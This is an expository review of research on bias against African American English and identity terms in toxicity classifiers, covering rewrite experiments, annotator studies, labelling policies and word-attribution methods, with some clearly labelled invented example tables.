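To study grammar, Harris and colleagues compiled phrases in four categories: auxiliary verbs ("we was"), markers of habit or duration ("he be"), words placed before a verb ("she done") and sentence structure ("don't never"). They compared the labels of tweets containing these phrases with those of the whole collection, without rewriting the phrases. The Davidson classifier labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5% overall. The Founta classifier labelled between 20.3% and 21.7% abusive, compared with 19.9% overall. Harris and colleagues conclude that none of the four categories had much effect by itself.

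This comparison is a weak test of whether grammar matters, because every tweet in it had a high AAE score. A tweet without a listed phrase could still contain other AAE grammar. A search for phrases can't find a missing word, so it overlooks sentences like "He nice". The list includes "gonna" and "wanna", which people use in many varieties of English. Only 138 tweets matched the category for sentence structure. Harris and colleagues call for a direct comparison with equivalent sentences in other varieties of English.

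Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and on AAE versions of the same messages. Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by applying features from a list of nine, such as leaving out "is", using double negatives and writing "-in'" for "-ing". 18 of the 19 models called the AAE versions "toxic" more often than the originals, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 were also more likely to call the AAE versions angry, by 15.3 points on average.

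These results are evidence that current language models react to AAE grammar and spelling as well as to AAE vocabulary. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 20 pairs. If a few of the rewritten messages sounded harsher than the originals, most of the models could have reacted to those same few. The original messages were also confrontational, so the gap could be different for friendly posts. Because Törnberg changed several features at once, the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

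*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares dialect features, using categories adapted from Harris and colleagues. It reports that sentence structure, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", had the largest effect on how much six language models preferred to continue a sentence in standard English. This result may not carry over to toxicity scores, which are a different measure.

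A fuller experiment would score four versions of each message, with and without AAE grammar and with and without swearing. The following scores are invented:

| | No swear word | Swear word |
|---|---|---|
| White-aligned grammar | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| AAE grammar | 0.12 | 0.85 |

Here AAE grammar adds 0.07 to the score of a message without swearing and 0.25 to the score of one with it, so swearing raises the score more in AAE. An experiment with only two of the four versions could not show this. Harris and colleagues compared the two AAE versions, and none of the studies described here tested all four.

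### Bias against words or against a dialect

The profanity result could mean that the classifiers are biased against certain words and not against AAE. They would then give "ass" a high score whoever wrote it, and AAE tweets would score higher on average only because they contain such words more often. A developer who accepts this explanation would add harmless swearing from all kinds of writers to the training data.

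The other reading is that the words are part of the dialect. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), AAE is often mistaken for obscene language, particularly because of its distinctive words and suffixes. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him". Harris and colleagues describe this use of "ass" as a grammatical construction common across regional varieties of AAE. A classifier that penalises this use is penalising AAE grammar, even if it reacts to a single word.

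Both readings can be right that the classifier relies on a word, and that this produces a disparity between dialects because AAE speakers use the word more. The disagreement is over what a fair comparison should hold constant. Removing the swear words helps show whether anything else raises the score, but it is a poor test of whether the classifier treats AAE speakers fairly, because it removes some of their language that the classifier misclassifies. A better test of fairness keeps the word and changes its function, for example by comparing "I saw his ass yesterday" with "He's an ass". A classifier that distinguished the two uses would score only the second sentence as an insult.

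### When rewording changes the meaning

Replacing a word can easily change a tweet's meaning, as the published examples from Harris and colleagues show. One tweet mentions a stranger who "knew about her ass", meaning simply "knew about her". The reworded version has "her butt", which makes the remark about her body. The Davidson classifier nevertheless changed its label from offensive to normal. Replacing "her ass" with "her" would have kept the meaning.

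In another example, "These bitches don't mean us NO good" became "These people don't mean us NO good", and the Davidson label again changed from offensive to normal. Many readers would find the original demeaning to women and the new version only distrustful, so the new label may be right. Some of the drop in flags therefore comes from rewrites that made messages less offensive, and that part of the drop isn't evidence that the classifier was wrong about the originals.

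### FuzzE and machine-made AAE

Rewriting by hand is slow, and many datasets contain little AAE. Rios (2020), in *FuzzE*, tried to estimate a classifier's unfairness by turning tweets in standard English into AAE-like text automatically. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. Rios used three methods:

- Back-translation translates a tweet into French, then uses a model trained on AAE tweets to translate it into AAE-like English.
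- Retrieval replaces the tweet with the real AAE tweet whose content words are most similar.
- The template method keeps the original content words but takes the words that mark the style from a retrieved tweet.

These methods tended to lose offensive words, so Rios added the missing ones to the end of the new text. The classifier then scored the original and generated tweets. Rios assumed that each generated tweet deserved the same label as its original. To estimate unfairness, Rios used a measure from Dixon and colleagues, which adds up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The two groups were standard English and generated AAE. Rios also calculated a similar figure for missed offensive tweets.

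To check FuzzE's estimates, Rios trained 100 simple classifiers on different samples of the same data and ranked them by unfairness, once using generated AAE and once using real AAE tweets. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the three methods' estimates were averaged, the correlations for missed offensive tweets were 0.53 on one dataset and 0.49 on the Davidson data. FuzzE was less reliable for false positives, the error that has caused most concern about AAE, with correlations of only 0.27 and 0.33.

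The test was demanding because the 100 classifiers differed only in their training samples, and FuzzE might rank more varied classifiers more accurately. But its results depended heavily on the added words. Without them, the false positive correlation on the Davidson data fell from 0.33 to −0.58, so FuzzE tended to rank fairer classifiers as less fair.

The generated text was often poor. The template method turned "My fucking cousin cracks me up" into "My her b-day cousin. fucking". Back-translation changed "you're" to "y'all be" in an insult to one person, although "be" in AAE normally marks a habit. One annotator relabelled 100 generated tweets for each method and dataset, and agreed with 70% to 91% of the original labels. The rewriting may not explain all of the disagreement, because the annotator might also have disagreed with some labels on the original tweets. Rios recommends FuzzE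 for screening many models cheaply, and advises developers to label real AAE wherever a classifier could harm minority groups.

### Starting from real AAE

Machine-made AAE can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate how a classifier responds to real AAE. Caricature, like the "fo sho" added in an earlier experiment, could raise a score for reasons unrelated to how people write. Text with only a few textbook features could produce a smaller effect than real AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier findings that synthetic AAE underestimates the effects of real dialect.

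A language model translated 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE. Three native AAE speakers checked whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples. All three gave the same answer in 91.3% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how many translations were accurate.

The second translation helps separate reactions to dialect from translation errors. If a model labels the original tweet and its back-translation differently, the translation may have changed the meaning, so the researchers leave that tweet out. They also leave out back-translations that the speakers found unnatural. In a test of sentiment labels, the language model Gemma 3 labelled about 15% of all tweets differently in AAE and standard English, and about 13% of the tweets that passed both checks. The translation errors that these checks detect therefore explain little of the difference. The checks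 can still miss a change that the second translation reverses, such as a swear word that disappears in standard English and returns in AAE.

### Dialect and stated identity

Testing for racial bias by stating the writer's race or using a typical name can't replace a dialect test, even though a message in AAE may also lead a language model to infer the writer's race. In Törnberg's results, all 19 models were slightly more likely to call people with Black names hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in AAE, by 30.5 points.

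In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how language models respond to a user's stated race and to AAE. They gave the models the same writing tasks, introduced either by a standard English request that stated the user's race or by an AAE request that did not. They did not include AAE requests that also stated the user's race, so the experiment cannot show whether stating race changes the response to AAE.

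The AAE prompt also shows how hard it is to change dialect alone. The control prompt begins "Write a short one-sentence response", while the AAE prompt begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The AAE prompt is more casual and asks for help, so a model could be reacting to either difference rather than to dialect. Adding an equally casual prompt in white-aligned English would separate informality from dialect. Toxicity audits need the same control when they compare AAE with formal sentences.

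## Studies of the people who label the data

Rewriting a message can show which features raise a classifier's score, but not why the classifier learned to associate them with abuse. It may have learned this from its training labels. In two widely used Twitter datasets, annotators labelled AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive" more often than other tweets, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn any mistake the annotators made consistently. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by changing what annotators know about a post, measuring what annotators believe, and giving the same posts to different groups of people.

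### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta data. The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the dialect that the Blodgett model had assigned to it, and a third also saw a note on the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five ratings in each condition, from separate sets of workers.

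The table shows the results for AAE tweets. The means count "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| Condition | Offensive to anyone, "yes" (%) | Mean | Offensive to me, "yes" (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5 | 0.55 | 26.9 | 0.33 |
| Told the dialect | 33.1 | 0.44 | 23.2 | 0.30 |
| Told the likely race | 30.1 | 0.44 | 18.0 | 0.25 |

Both notes lowered the ratings for "anyone", but only the note on race clearly lowered the ratings for "me". Since the tweets were the same, the labels must depend partly on what annotators know or assume about the writer. They depend even more on the question, since asking the control group about "anyone" instead of "me" raised the mean rating by 0.22, twice the effect of either note.

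The experiment probably overstates the effect of knowing the dialect alone, because the instructions nearly told workers how to answer. Both groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the n-word variant and the suffix "-ass" as examples. The version about race also included worked examples, including one that marked "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game" as not toxic. Some workers may have just followed these hints. Sap and colleagues add that some may have answered to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of the workers were white.

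The study reports these ratings only for AAE tweets. If the notes also made workers more lenient towards white-aligned tweets, the gap between the dialects would have narrowed by less than 0.11. The lower ratings are also not necessarily correct, because the sample deliberately included tweets that earlier annotators had labelled abusive or hateful.

### What annotators believe

*Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap and a partly different team, examines which people rate AAE as toxic, and why. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were in AAE, five contained swearing and five expressed prejudice against Black people, and no post fit more than one category. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, some of which combined AAE or anti-Black content with swearing or slurs. Two white conservatives,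 two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post.

The participants also answered questions on seven scales, which covered support for free speech even when it is offensive, the harm of hate speech, racist beliefs, traditional values, the idea that there is one correct form of English, empathy, and altruism. The scale for racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

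According to the paper's abstract, people who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, and Sabadin and colleagues repeat the finding as the abstract states it. The detailed results are much weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated only slightly with how racist people found the AAE posts (a correlation of 0.089, or less than 1% of the variation) and not significantly with how offensive people found them. In the second study, the link with offensiveness narrowly missed statistical significance and the link with racism ratings disappeared.

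In the first study, annotators' racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with their ratings of how offensive the anti-Black posts were, and at −0.57 with their ratings of how racist the posts were. The research is therefore strong evidence that people with racist beliefs overlook racism, but weak evidence that they penalise AAE.

Other attitudes mattered somewhat more for AAE. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was larger for posts with the n-word variant. In the first study, traditional values correlated at 0.25 with finding swearing offensive. Because many high-scoring AAE tweets contain swear words, annotators' views on swearing may affect those tweets' labels more than their views on the dialect do.

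The researchers expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but neither study found a difference. In the first study, the gap in offensiveness ratings was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. With about 83 Black and 545 white participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.37, which rules out a large difference but not a modest one. The study also used only five posts, which the researchers had chosen to be free of slurs. The second study included reclaimed slurs, but only about 35 of its annotators were Black.

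### Separate panels for African American and LGBTQ annotators

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings from annotators with different identities on a much larger scale. One pool of annotators was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments data. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

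The pools differed little on average. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and not statistically significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

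Larger disagreements on individual comments went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal. One comment said a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." All five control annotators called it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. The split was reversed for a comment pointing out that a killer was black and the victims white.

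Some of these disagreements must be due to chance, because each panel has only five people. If individual ratings of a comment vary with a standard deviation of one point, two panels from the same pool will differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. When people are evenly divided, two panels will split five to nothing on about one comment in 512. Goyal and colleagues picked their examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so a few may be accidents. The high share of comments that mention identity doesn't rule out chance, since people within one pool may also disagree more about such comments. Comparing two panels from the same pool would show how much disagreement to expect by chance, and therefore how much the raters' identity could explain.

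The hiring process may have reduced the differences. A contractor tested candidates on 50 practice questions, explained their mistakes and chose the highest scorers. This could have screened out people whose idea of toxicity differed from the official one, although the questions avoided ambiguous cases about the two groups.

### Stereotypes about the group in the post

An annotator's opinion of the people a post is about can also affect the label. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 Gab posts about these groups as hate speech or not. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed, so stereotypes may matter less for ordinary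 posts.

Annotators labeled 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for each additional point they gave that group for competence on an eight-point scale. At that rate, an annotator who gave a group the highest score would label about 23% more posts about it as hate speech than one who gave it the lowest. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

This bias leads people to overlook attacks on groups they look down on. *Annotators with Attitudes* reports similar results for anti-Black posts. Prejudice that makes people miss abuse can't easily explain why classifiers give high scores to harmless comments about gay people. The imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in their training comments could produce those scores even if every label were correct.

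An earlier version of the work, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), also covers classifiers. The researchers trained BERT 100 times on different subsets of 27,665 Gab posts. They measured stereotypes by how closely ordinary English text associates each group's name with words for competence, rather than by asking people. The classifiers produced more false positives and missed more hate speech in posts about groups whose names were weakly associated with competence. This doesn't show that the annotators' stereotypes caused the errors, because Gab users may also attack those groups more often or in different ways, which would make the posts harder to classify.

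### How much annotators' backgrounds explain

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), the largest analysis so far, combines four datasets with more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 people. Its statistical model gives each annotator and each text a separate baseline, which many earlier analyses did not do. Without this baseline, one strict annotator who rates 200 comments counts as 200 pieces of evidence that people of the annotator's age or race are strict.

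In the two datasets analysed in full, no annotator characteristic predicted the ratings by itself. Text features accounted for 5 of the 7 effects that remained in one dataset and 11 of the 15 in the other. Combinations of traits also mattered. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones.

In one dataset, the number of national, religious or political groups named in a comment predicted how offensive people found it. Many of these comments were about controversial subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Maurer and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn from such ratings to react to the names themselves. This could happen even if every annotator read each comment carefully and judged it fairly.

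They also split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves that had similar backgrounds and had rated the same texts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, so a finding about what women or conservatives consider toxic may not hold for another group of women or conservatives. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a trait it drops could still have a slight influence. The text features were general, such as sentence complexity and counts of slurs, so the analysis leaves the question about AAE open.

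*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), by contrast, identifies ethnic background as a systematic source of disagreement about toxicity. The two results are compatible because this paper concentrates on texts that split annotators into opposing groups, and a trait can matter a great deal for a few divisive comments but hardly at all on average. Goyal and colleagues describe the same pattern. *PluriHarms* (2026), which studied prompts to AI systems rather than social media posts, found that 10 of 13 traits significantly predicted how harmful people considered a prompt. Together, however, the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

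### How the panel changes the error rate

Even a few disputed comments can change the result of an audit. Perspective API scored the "not brown enough" comment at 0.56, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Suppose control annotators always call it toxic and African American annotators never do, as in the two panels above. A panel of five with two African American members labels it toxic by three votes to two, so the flag counts as correct. Replacing one control annotator with a third African American annotator reverses the vote and makes the same flag a false positive.

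The following test set of 220 comments is invented. It assumes that each disputed comment divides the two pools completely.

| Comments | Number | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to both pools | 150 | 6 |
| Toxic to both pools | 30 | 27 |
| Toxic only to the control pool | 20 | 15 |
| Toxic only to the African American pool | 20 | 3 |

If most of the panel comes from the control pool, 170 comments count as acceptable, and the classifier flags 9 of them, a false positive rate of 5.3%. If most of the panel is African American, a partly different set of 170 comments counts as acceptable, and the classifier flags 21 of them, or 12.4%. The false negative rate also rises, from 16% (8 of 50) to 40% (20 of 50).

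Both panels call 50 comments toxic, so comparing how often each pool uses the label would show no difference. The choice of annotators can therefore matter even though the average differences between the pools are small. It matters here because the invented classifier tends to match the control pool's label when the pools disagree. Goyal and colleagues saw the same tendency in Perspective API, whose scores were closer to the control pool's judgement for most of the disputed comments they examined.

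### Whose judgement should count

An auditor who reports a false positive rate has to decide which labels are correct. The usual method is a majority vote among annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority and nine that discard texts on which annotators disagreed. More than half of the datasets it covers don't report who the annotators were. One argument for a majority vote is that it keeps one careless or eccentric person from deciding a label. Another is that a site for the general public has reason to care what most readers would find abusive.

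Under majority voting, a minority group of annotators can almost never decide a label on its own. If 13% of annotators are Black, as in the first study for *Annotators with Attitudes*, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a Black majority less than 2% of the time. This matters because annotators often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, however, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive", not about whether it was acceptable.

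Another answer is to rely on members of the group that a post is about, as Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue in *ModelCitizens*. They had three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rate each of 6,822 machine-generated posts, many with added conversation. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Members of a group know its language and experience the abuse, so they are better placed to say whether a post would hurt them.

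But annotators from the same group can disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected at random. When Black annotators judged whether to report posts containing the n-word, agreement was 0.17 if they imagined a Black author and −0.06 if they imagined a non-Black author. There were only six of these annotators, recruited through professional networks in AI, so even people with similar training disagreed. Two annotators of posts containing another slur interpreted "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them thought of Beyoncé.

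The relevant experts on AAE are people who speak it, but Suvarna and colleagues matched annotators to the group each post targeted. Race is an imperfect substitute for speaking AAE, which may be one reason Black and white annotators rated AAE posts so similarly. In-group labels may also have little practical benefit over mixed ones. A classifier trained on labels from the targeted groups agreed with those groups' judgements on 75.2% of 669 test posts, compared with 74.9% for one trained on a majority vote of members and outsiders, a difference of about two posts.

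Some researchers train models to predict how each annotator, or each kind of annotator, would label a message, instead of predicting a single label decided by vote. This preserves the disagreement among annotators. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) suggests that such a system could report how many people would consider a message hateful. A site could then choose whose objections to act on, and an auditor could report a separate error rate for each group of annotators.

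There is often too little data to predict annotators' opinions well. In the datasets used for *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), each text had about four ratings in the hate speech data and six in the toxicity data, even after the researchers had removed texts with too few. Maurer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether demographic information improves such models, and their own split test suggests that a model fitted to one group of annotators may not suit another group with the same backgrounds. Even with a set of predicted opinions, a site still has to decide whether to remove the post.

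The remaining option is to judge labels against a written policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one stated rule. The paper recommends prescriptive annotation for a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. Users can read the rule and appeal decisions that break it, and an auditor can check a disputed label against the policy's text instead of counting annotators' votes. Under a policy that explicitly allows reclaimed slurs and non-hostile swearing, flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" would be an error regardless of what annotators thought of it.

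People still have to interpret written rules. The 18 annotators who labelled the Gab collection were research assistants who had trained in person with a detailed manual, yet their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance. A measure that allows for the rarity of hate speech gives 0.67, which still leaves many disputed posts. Törnberg's results suggest that having language models apply the rules would not necessarily remove bias against AAE. A policy can also be unfair itself, for example by banning offensive words whatever their meaning, and an audit against that policy will not count the resulting flags as errors.

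## How attribution methods assign a score to words

Research on annotators can suggest why a classifier learned to react to a group's name, but auditors use attribution methods to check whether the name raised the score of a particular comment. These methods give each word a number that should reflect how much it contributed to the score. Software often displays the numbers as highlighting, so an auditor who sees "Muslim" highlighted in a harmless comment has a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the word. Different methods can highlight different words in the same comment because they measure different things.

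| Method | Access needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores only | How much does the score change if this word is missing? |
| Gradient | Inside of the model | How strongly would the score respond to a small change in this word? |
| Gradient times input | Inside of the model | Roughly how much does this word add, judging by that response? |
| Integrated gradients | Inside of the model | How much of the difference from an empty comment is due to this word? |
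| LIME | Scores only | What weight does this word have in a simple imitation of the classifier? |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Scores only | How much does this word add on average, whichever other words are present? |
| Attention | Inside of the model | How much weight does the network give this position when it combines information? |

### Occlusion

To find a word's occlusion score, an auditor scores the comment, removes the word, scores the comment again and subtracts the second score from the first. If f(x) is the score of comment x:

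occlusion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Testing a 20-word comment by removing one word at a time takes 21 queries, one for the full comment and one for each removal. The auditor needs only the classifier's scores, so the method works on a commercial service. If a service returns only a decision, the auditor can still see whether removing a word reverses it.

A word's score depends on how the auditor removes the word. Deleting it can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a blank produces text unlike the training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, warn that the score may then change because the text is unusual rather than because the word mattered.

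Occlusion also differs from a swap test, which replaces "gay" with another group's name instead of removing it. If "straight" had an equally high occlusion score in the same sentence, the classifier would be relying on identity terms without treating the two groups differently.

### Gradients

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the toxicity score would change if each number changed slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, but one forward and one backward pass through the network cover all the words.

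A word's gradient has as many numbers as its embedding, so the auditor has to reduce them to one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a word's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.1, 0.3). One option is to use the gradient's length, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, which measures how sensitive the classifier's score is to small changes in the embedding.

Another option, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds the results. Here that gives 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.3 = −0.1. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this approximates the effect of setting the embedding to zero. The negative result means that the word slightly lowers the score, although the classifier is sensitive to it.

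The approximation assumes that the score changes at a constant rate, which often isn't true. Once a comment is clearly toxic, its score may hardly respond to small changes, and the gradient can be close to zero even for the insult that made it toxic. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The auditor chooses a baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, and moves from it to the actual comment in small steps. The attribution is the average gradient over these steps multiplied by the difference between the comment's embeddings and the baseline.

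"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient assigns the input no importance. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 2. That average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1. When the method is applied to a comment, the attributions always add up to the difference between the comment's score and the baseline's score.

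### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both rely on removing several words at a time. LIME runs the classifier on many versions of a comment with random words missing, then fits a simple model to the scores by adding up one weight per word. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights are the attributions, and they are reliable only if the simple model closely matches the classifier's scores.

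Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The auditor starts with all the words removed, puts them back one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. That change depends on which words are already there, so a word's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders of adding the words. The values add up to the difference between the full comment's score and the empty comment's.

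A 20-word comment has more than a million versions with different words missing, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values from a sample of them. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that some of these versions may be very different from anything in the training data. They also show that two reasonable methods can disagree. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley method divides it equally. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

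The methods also differ in how long they take to run. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, timed them on comments from the Civil Comments data. With BERT, computing a gradient took about 0.03 seconds per comment, a version of SHAP took 0.14 and occlusion took 0.33. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the times were 0.24, 1.4 and 4.2 seconds.

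### Attention

Many networks, including BERT, compute attention weights, which determine how much of the information at each position goes into the next step. Each word has a weight, which can be used as its attribution score. But by the time the network applies the weights, each position may already contain information from other words, so a high weight on "gay" could reflect an insult next to it.

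Bastings and Filippova review experiments in which very different attention weights produced the same prediction. In another experiment, researchers trained models to give little attention to words that the models demonstrably relied on. A developer could in principle use this technique to make a biased classifier look fair. Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which words mattered should use a method designed for that purpose, but accept that attention can be worth studying for other reasons.

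### Signed and magnitude-only scores

A signed attribution shows whether a word raised or lowered the score. In "I'm proud of my gay son", "gay" might have an occlusion score of 0.30 and "proud" a score of −0.30. A magnitude-only method drops the sign, so it would highlight both words equally. Gradient length and attention weights are magnitude-only because they are never negative, and occlusion becomes magnitude-only if an auditor ignores the sign.

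An auditor looking for false positives needs to know whether a word raised or lowered the toxicity score, because a word that lowered it can't be the reason for a flag. The sign of a word's attribution depends on which label the software is explaining. If that label is "not toxic", "gay" gets the negative number and "proud" the positive one.

Magnitude-only scores prevent opposite effects from canceling out. A gradient with components 0.3 and −0.3, for example, has an average of zero but a length of 0.42. Wang and colleagues therefore tested several methods in both forms.

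### When one word's effect depends on another

The following scores are invented. They come from a classifier that reacts strongly to "gay" and "kiss" together.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Two men in the final scene | 0.05 |
| Two gay men in the final scene | 0.40 |
| Two men kiss in the final scene | 0.10 |
| Two gay men kiss in the final scene | 0.85 |

Removing "gay" from the last sentence lowers the classifier's score from 0.85 to 0.10, so the word's occlusion score is 0.75. Removing "kiss" lowers the classifier's score to 0.40, so its occlusion score is 0.45. The two occlusion scores add up to 1.20, but removing both words lowers the classifier's score by only 0.80.

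To calculate the Shapley values, the auditor adds the words in both possible orders, leaving the rest of the sentence in place:

| Order | Added by "gay" | Added by "kiss" |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay" first | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| "Kiss" first | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.80, as they should. Neither method shows that the two words have a joint effect. Alone, "gay" adds 0.35 and "kiss" adds 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present. Occlusion counts this 0.40 twice, once for each word, while the Shapley method gives half of it to each. An auditor who saw only the Shapley value of 0.55 for "gay" could not tell whether the word always adds that amount or adds much more in some sentences than in others.

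A single score per word can't express the joint effect of two words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases instead. In this example, a pair score could show the joint effect of 0.40 separately. But a 20-word comment has 190 pairs of words, so the results are harder to read.

### Why reliance on dialect can escape inspection

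Joint effects can also hide a word's influence completely. Suppose a classifier scores "Iont know, sumn came up" at 0.80. Either "iont" or "sumn" alone is enough to raise the score from 0.05 to 0.80, and having both raises it no further.

Removing "iont" leaves "sumn", so the score stays at 0.80 and the occlusion score of "iont" is zero. The occlusion score of "sumn" is also zero, for the same reason. An auditor who checked the comment word by word would conclude that neither spelling mattered, although together they account for 0.75 of the 0.80. Gradients can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing one changes nothing and the gradient is also zero.

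Shapley values do detect the effect. Whichever spelling is added first raises the score by 0.75 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.375. However, the values shrink as the number of markers grows. If a message contained ten features that were each sufficient alone, each would have a Shapley value of 0.075. An ordinary word could easily score higher, and an auditor who looked only at the highest-scoring words might miss the dialect's effect.

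This situation is more likely with AAE, whose features can run through a whole message, than with an identity term, which may appear only once. The auditor can add up the Shapley values of all the AAE features, or remove all of them at once, but both approaches require a list of the features. When the feature is a missing word, as in "He nice", attribution has no word to highlight. Rewriting the whole message avoids these problems, so it is a better first test for dialect than word-by-word attribution.

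### Necessity and sufficiency

In the "gay" and "kiss" example, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence only if it contained both words, so each word is necessary for the flag but not sufficient. In the dialect example, either spelling is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) measures the two properties separately.

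Their example is "I hate women". In a good hate speech classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because the sentence would not be hate speech without a group's name, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful in itself. The method has three steps:

1. Choose random sets of words in a sentence that the classifier flags. To measure a word's necessity, every set has to include the word. To measure its sufficiency, every set has to leave it out.
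2. Replace the chosen words with text from a language model trained only on harmless posts.
3. Classify the new sentences. Necessity is high if replacing the word usually removes the flag. Sufficiency is high if sentences that keep the word usually remain flagged although other words have changed.

In the second step, it matters that the language model was trained on harmless posts. A model trained on all kinds of posts might complete a sentence about Muslims with abuse, which a good classifier would be right to flag.

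Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets: the Davidson data, the Founta data, and a set of Reddit posts collected by Bertie Vidgen and colleagues. One classifier in each pair learned to detect only hate, and the other learned to detect any abuse. They measured necessity and sufficiency on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups.

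| Classifier | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | Women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Women | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
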